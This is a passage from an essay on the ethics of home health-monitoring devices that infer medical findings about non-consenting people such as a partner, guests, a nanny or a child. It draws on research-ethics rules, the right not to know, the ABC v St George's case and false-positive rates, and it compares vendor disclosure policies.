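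NIH thought that a label such as "father" or "spouse" usually wouldn't readily identify a relative, while the geneticists' society warned that "the father of this participant" might. This is debatable in a study of thousands of families, but in Ana's home "partner" can only mean Ben.

The current federal definition also covers anyone about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information, as the University of Pittsburgh notes in its guidance on family members. A screening system does something close to this, since it can produce information about Ben's memory without anyone reporting it.

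Mendelian imputation, a recent genetic method, raises almost the same problem. It reconstructs part of a missing parent's DNA from relatives who agreed to give samples, though the parent never consented. Van de Weijer and colleagues argue that if only one parent is missing, the result is personal data about that parent and needs the parent's consent. They think this holds even if the reconstruction is inaccurate, because people will still attribute it to the parent and it can lead to discrimination.

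They also argue that the reason for the missing consent matters:

- If the parent refused or withdrew, researchers should not reconstruct the DNA.
- If the parent was invited and never replied, a review board should decide whether the relatives' consent is enough.
- If nobody has contacted the parent, researchers should ask first.
- If researchers can't find out which of these happened, they should assume a refusal.

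Ben is the easiest case under this scheme because he refused. Nobody has asked the cleaner or the weekend guest for consent, so someone should ask them.

A waiver wouldn't help Ana much either. Under the federal rules, a board can waive consent only if the research carries no more than minimal risk, won't harm people's rights and welfare, and can't practicably be done without the waiver or without identifiable data. Where appropriate, researchers must also inform people afterwards. Ana can ask Ben at any time, so she can't claim that getting consent is impracticable. Pittsburgh advises researchers not to base that claim on lack of time or money. Ana would also be deciding on her own request, when the rules leave that decision to a board.

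Some of the reasoning doesn't apply to a home. Research rules are strict partly because participants take risks to produce knowledge for others, while a finding about Ben might help Ben. Doctors also take family histories without contacting the relatives, and Pittsburgh accepts that research faces stricter rules than care. Ana could say that she is caring for Ben, not studying him. But a doctor uses a family history to treat the patient who supplied it, and keeps it confidential, whereas Ana would be obtaining new information about someone who has declined this kind of care.

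The argument from privacy is stronger in a shared home than in research. A researcher who reads that a participant's father was depressed will probably never meet the father, but Ana will see Ben every day and may treat him differently. She is therefore free to talk about what she has noticed herself, but her opt-in can't authorise the system to make findings about him.

### The right not to know

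If the finding exists anyway, Ana may at first want to tell Ben, but he might prefer not to hear it, particularly if little can be done. *The Right to Know* (Schaefer and Savulescu, 2018) describes three grounds for a right not to know. The news could harm his interests, for example by making him anxious. Privacy may include control over what he learns about himself, as the legal scholar Graeme Laurie has argued. And someone who forces the news on him makes a decision about his life for him.

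Critics reply that people need information to run their own lives, so it is incoherent to defend ignorance in the name of autonomy. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, answers that people can decline a genetic test and still direct their own lives. That seems right about Ben. If he would rather live the next few years without a forecast, that is a choice about how to live them. Bortolotti's answer is weaker if he is about to sign a 20-year loan without knowing that his memory may be failing.

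Schaefer and Savulescu think the same three grounds also support a right to know. If Ben should control information about himself, Ana may neither hide it from him nor force it on him. A European convention on medicine and human rights protects the right to know and the right not to know in the same article, according to *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis*. Both rights belong to Ben, and neither gives Ana a claim to the finding.

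Most people seem to want such information. In a 2006 survey that Schaefer and Savulescu cite, 97% of 105 participants in brain imaging studies wanted to hear about any incurable cancer the researchers noticed, but these participants had volunteered for a scan. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* points out that survey researchers usually ask about accurate information that people can act on, and seldom about uncertain results that they can't. A kitchen speaker's guess about someone's memory is an uncertain result.

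Asking Ben whether he wants to hear about signs of memory decline would also suggest to him that the system had found some. *A Qualitative Exploration of Ethical Aspects of Using AI in Parkinson Disease* cites a similar objection, that people must understand they are at risk before they can choose not to learn more. Ana can avoid this problem by asking before there is any finding to reveal. She could ask Ben now what he would want if the system ever picked up something about his health by mistake, and whether his answer would be different for a condition with no cure.

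Geneticists have a similar problem with relatives they have never met. *Cascade counselling and testing* (de Wert, van El and colleagues, 2025) recommends actively informing relatives who face a high risk of serious harm that treatment can prevent or greatly reduce. Telling relatives that a test exists can serve their autonomy by letting them decide whether to take it. The recommendations are more cautious where the risk is low or little can be done. By that standard, a well-supported warning about treatable apnoea is easier to justify than one about dementia, although some memory problems have treatable causes, such as a vitamin deficiency.

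People who had received unsolicited letters about hereditary cancer mostly favoured the practice, according to *The experience of receiving a letter from a cancer genetics clinic*. But some worried about how such a letter would affect someone who was depressed or had few people to turn to.

### The duty to warn

The best-known English case on warning relatives concerns a man who killed his wife in 2007. A court convicted him of manslaughter on grounds of diminished responsibility and sent him to a secure hospital, where doctors came to suspect he had Huntington's disease. His two daughters might have inherited it, but he didn't want them to know. One daughter, known in the case as ABC, became pregnant in 2009, and he insisted that nobody tell her in case she ended the pregnancy. Tests confirmed his disease that November. She gave birth in April 2010, learned of his diagnosis in August and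 later tested positive.

ABC sued three health service bodies, saying that she would have had a termination if they had warned her in time. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020) reports that Mrs Justice Yip held that one of the three, the trust treating ABC's father, owed ABC a duty to balance her interest in knowing against his confidentiality and the public interest in keeping medical information private. That trust had also given ABC family therapy, knew her circumstances and had foreseen that silence might harm her. The geneticists at another trust had no such relationship with her and owed her no duty.

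ABC still lost. Medical experts disagreed about whether the doctors should have told her, and the judge found that a responsible body of opinion supported their decision not to. The judge also doubted that ABC would have ended the pregnancy if she had known. ABC herself hadn't wanted her sister to be told when her sister became pregnant.

The judgment is therefore narrower than a duty to warn. Middleton, Patch and colleagues (2020), in *Professional duties are now considered legal duties of care within genomic medicine*, quote the judge as saying that the duty is "not a free-standing duty of disclosure". But doctors who weigh the interests and conclude that they should warn someone must do so. Australian doctors may warn relatives about a serious threat without the patient's consent if the warning could lessen or prevent it, but they don't have to, as Tiller and Otlowski (2025) explain in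 *Clinicians’ discretion to contact patients’ at‐risk relatives about their genetic risk*.

The judge saw no reason to limit her reasoning to genetics, but it would be hard to apply to an assistant's vendor, because a company that has never dealt with Ben is more like the geneticists than like the trust that treated ABC. The case also concerned warning one person about another's disease. Telling Ben about his own health breaks nobody's confidence, so the usual argument against warning doesn't apply. The main objection is that he may not want to know.

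*ABC* becomes more relevant if Ben drives a bus and his lapses could hurt his passengers. Guidelines that de Wert and colleagues endorse allow doctors to break a confidence if they have tried to get consent, serious harm to identifiable people is likely, and disclosure would probably prevent it. Doctors must reveal no more than necessary. These rules are about relatives, and passengers aren't identifiable in the same way, but Ana could use most of the same steps. She should first urge Ben to see a doctor. If he refuses and she has seen him get lost on familiar roads, she has good reason to report that, though a score from the kitchen speaker would be a poor reason by itself.

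### False alarms and people who never asked

Suppose Ana has 20 healthy visitors a year and a system that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The visitors can't benefit, because they are healthy, but the system will produce an average of one false finding a year. The chance of at least one in any given year is about 64%. If the system checked each visitor for four conditions, with the same error rate for each, it would average four false findings a year.

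How far to trust an alert depends on how common the condition is among the people screened, as well as on the false-positive rate. Suppose the system also catches 80% of people who have the condition. People who ask for screening often have symptoms, so perhaps half of them have it. An alert about one of them is right about 94% of the time. If only 2% of visitors have the condition, an alert about a visitor is right about 25% of the time. The same device would give an identically worded alert in both cases, so Ana might well trust both alerts equally.

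People who ask for screening have accepted the risk of a false alarm in return for a chance of help. They can repeat the measurement for a month. A guest who stays two nights can't do that, and may have to pay a doctor to disprove a result they never asked for. Even then, the host may still believe the first result.

Research on detecting cardiac arrest shows how a device can reduce some of this harm. Eversdijk, Habibović and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection*, reviewed 43 articles to inform the design of wristbands that call for help when someone's heart stops. The case for such devices is strong, because about 40% of cardiac arrests outside hospital have no witness and at most about one person in six survives an arrest outside hospital. In the design they describe, the wristband first sounds or vibrates, then sends the wearer's location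 to the emergency services if the wearer doesn't cancel the alarm.

A healthy person can therefore correct the mistake in seconds, before anyone else hears of it. The fall alarm in Ana's kitchen can work the same way, but a guest can't cancel a false apnoea score by waving at the sensor.

Eversdijk and colleagues recommend that the device collect and store only what it needs to detect a cardiac arrest. They would postpone adding a screen for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, partly because two of the articles they reviewed estimated 1 million false positives for every 10 million people screened. They also noticed that sleep and activity data could reveal details of the lives of partners who hadn't consented, but found nothing in the literature on whether a partner should have a say.

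*Investigating Users’ Attitudes Toward Automated Smartwatch Cardiac Arrest Detection* reports that one participant in 20 didn't want the technology, even though it is meant to save lives. Those people can choose not to wear the watch, but a ceiling sensor in someone else's home is harder to avoid.

### Five policies compared

A vendor has five main ways to handle a finding about someone who never agreed. The table applies each to four cases in which the system has already detected something.

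| Policy | A guest's probable sleep apnoea | Ben's early memory decline | The nanny's pregnancy | Signs that a child is being hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard it unread | Guest may miss a useful warning | Respects his refusal but may delay care | She loses almost nothing | Leaves the child in danger |
| Tell the person directly | Helpful if true | Gives him news he declined | She may know already, or learn it from her employer's device | A toddler can't act on it |
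| Tell the account holder | Host learns a friend's medical information | Ana learns before he does | Employer learns before she has told anyone | Works only if Ana is neither the danger nor shielding it |
| Tell a professional | Requires the guest's name and contact details | A doctor could check it, but he hasn't agreed | Serves no purpose | Best option if someone checks the evidence first |
| Act only in an emergency | Guest hears nothing | Helps if he is in immediate danger | Helps if she collapses, without mentioning pregnancy | May catch an assault but misses a pattern |

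Discarding a guest's result is the best default. The alert is probably wrong, and the vendor can't send it privately without contact details, which the guest never gave. If Ana has already seen the result, she should tell her friend that the pad recorded the friend's breathing, apologise, and offer to share the result or delete it. Otherwise she would know something about her friend that the friend doesn't. Untreated apnoea can make people dangerously sleepy while driving, so the friend may be glad of the offer.

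Ben refused in advance, so the system should discard anything it infers about his memory. If the finding is true, discarding it may deprive him of months in which he could have planned or found a treatable cause. Sending it to his doctor instead would not resolve this, because the doctor would then have to raise it with him or conceal it. If Ana has already seen the alert, she should follow whatever he said he would want. If she never asked him what he would want, she can still mention lapses she has noticed herself and suggest a check-up. If he asks whether the system has found anything, she should answer truthfully.

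The nanny's pregnancy is the clearest case for discarding a finding, since she can learn of it without the system and could lose work if Ana knows. If Ana has already seen the finding, she must not act on it. But if she says nothing, the nanny can't challenge a later dismissal. Ana could tell her that the system recorded health data about her by mistake and offer her the whole record before deleting it. The nanny could then decide what to read, and Ana wouldn't have to announce a pregnancy to someone who may not know about it.

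Signs that a child is being hurt need the opposite default, since the child may have no other way to get help. NIH already advises researchers to warn participants that the researchers may have to report child abuse. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), advice from the US federal committee SACHRP, notes that researchers visiting homes may come across abuse or neglect. A vendor whose system looks for such signs should likewise tell everyone in the home beforehand what it will report and to whom.

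Such software is unproven, though, and a toddler crying while his hair is washed could trigger a false report and an investigation of his family. A trained person should therefore check the recording before anyone contacts the authorities. This lets a stranger hear a private moment, a serious intrusion but a smaller one than an unfounded investigation. If a child seems to be in immediate danger, the reviewer should call the emergency services. The alert shouldn't go only to the account holder, because she may be the person hurting the child.

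Discarding a finding unread also protects people less than it seems to, because the software has still made it. Iceland's data protection authority accepted a version of this policy. It stopped the company deCODE genetics from linking reconstructed genotypes to hospital records without consent, but later let the company generate the genotypes during an analysis as long as it didn't store them. van de Weijer and colleagues note that the arrangement remains controversial, partly because people may object to the use itself. It would be better for Ana's system not to analyse Ben's speech at all, although it will still produce some findings about him when it attributes speech to the wrong person.

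### Whether an unsought finding is different

Many people would say that Ana may pass on what she finds by accident but mustn't go looking for it. This view has some merit. A friend who happens to hear, through a thin wall, Ben stop breathing in his sleep has done nothing wrong and may tell him about it in the morning, but the same friend would wrong him by putting a microphone under his pillow, even if the result were the same.

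The difference becomes doubtful once a detector is left on for everyone. If Ana knows that the pad in the spare bed scores whoever sleeps there, a guest's apnoea score isn't an accident, even if she didn't want it, because she could have predicted it and prevented it by unplugging the pad. Geneticists make a similar distinction. By the criteria that de Wert and colleagues describe, testing counts as screening if nobody asked for it and the person has no medical reason to be tested. Testing by the pad meets both conditions for most guests, whatever Ana intended.

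Ana might answer that she left the system on for her mother, and that findings about others are a side effect. People sometimes excuse harms that someone foresaw but didn't intend, if the aim was important enough and there was no better way to achieve it. This defence works for a fall detector in the kitchen, which must respond to anyone on the floor because it can't wait to identify them, but not for monitoring the spare bed, since scoring a guest's breathing does nothing for Ana's mother.

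A finding therefore counts as incidental only if Ana couldn't reasonably have avoided it while protecting the person she meant to protect.

Allowing account holders to keep whatever turns up would also reward them for leaving detectors on. American courts often exclude evidence from unlawful searches, even though a guilty person may go free, partly so that the police gain nothing from such searches. A vendor could do the same by withholding from Ana any health finding that she had no permission to seek. But discouraging Ana from overusing her sensors doesn't justify leaving a child with someone who is hurting them. Credible evidence of such harm should reach someone who can help, even if the system should never have been listening.
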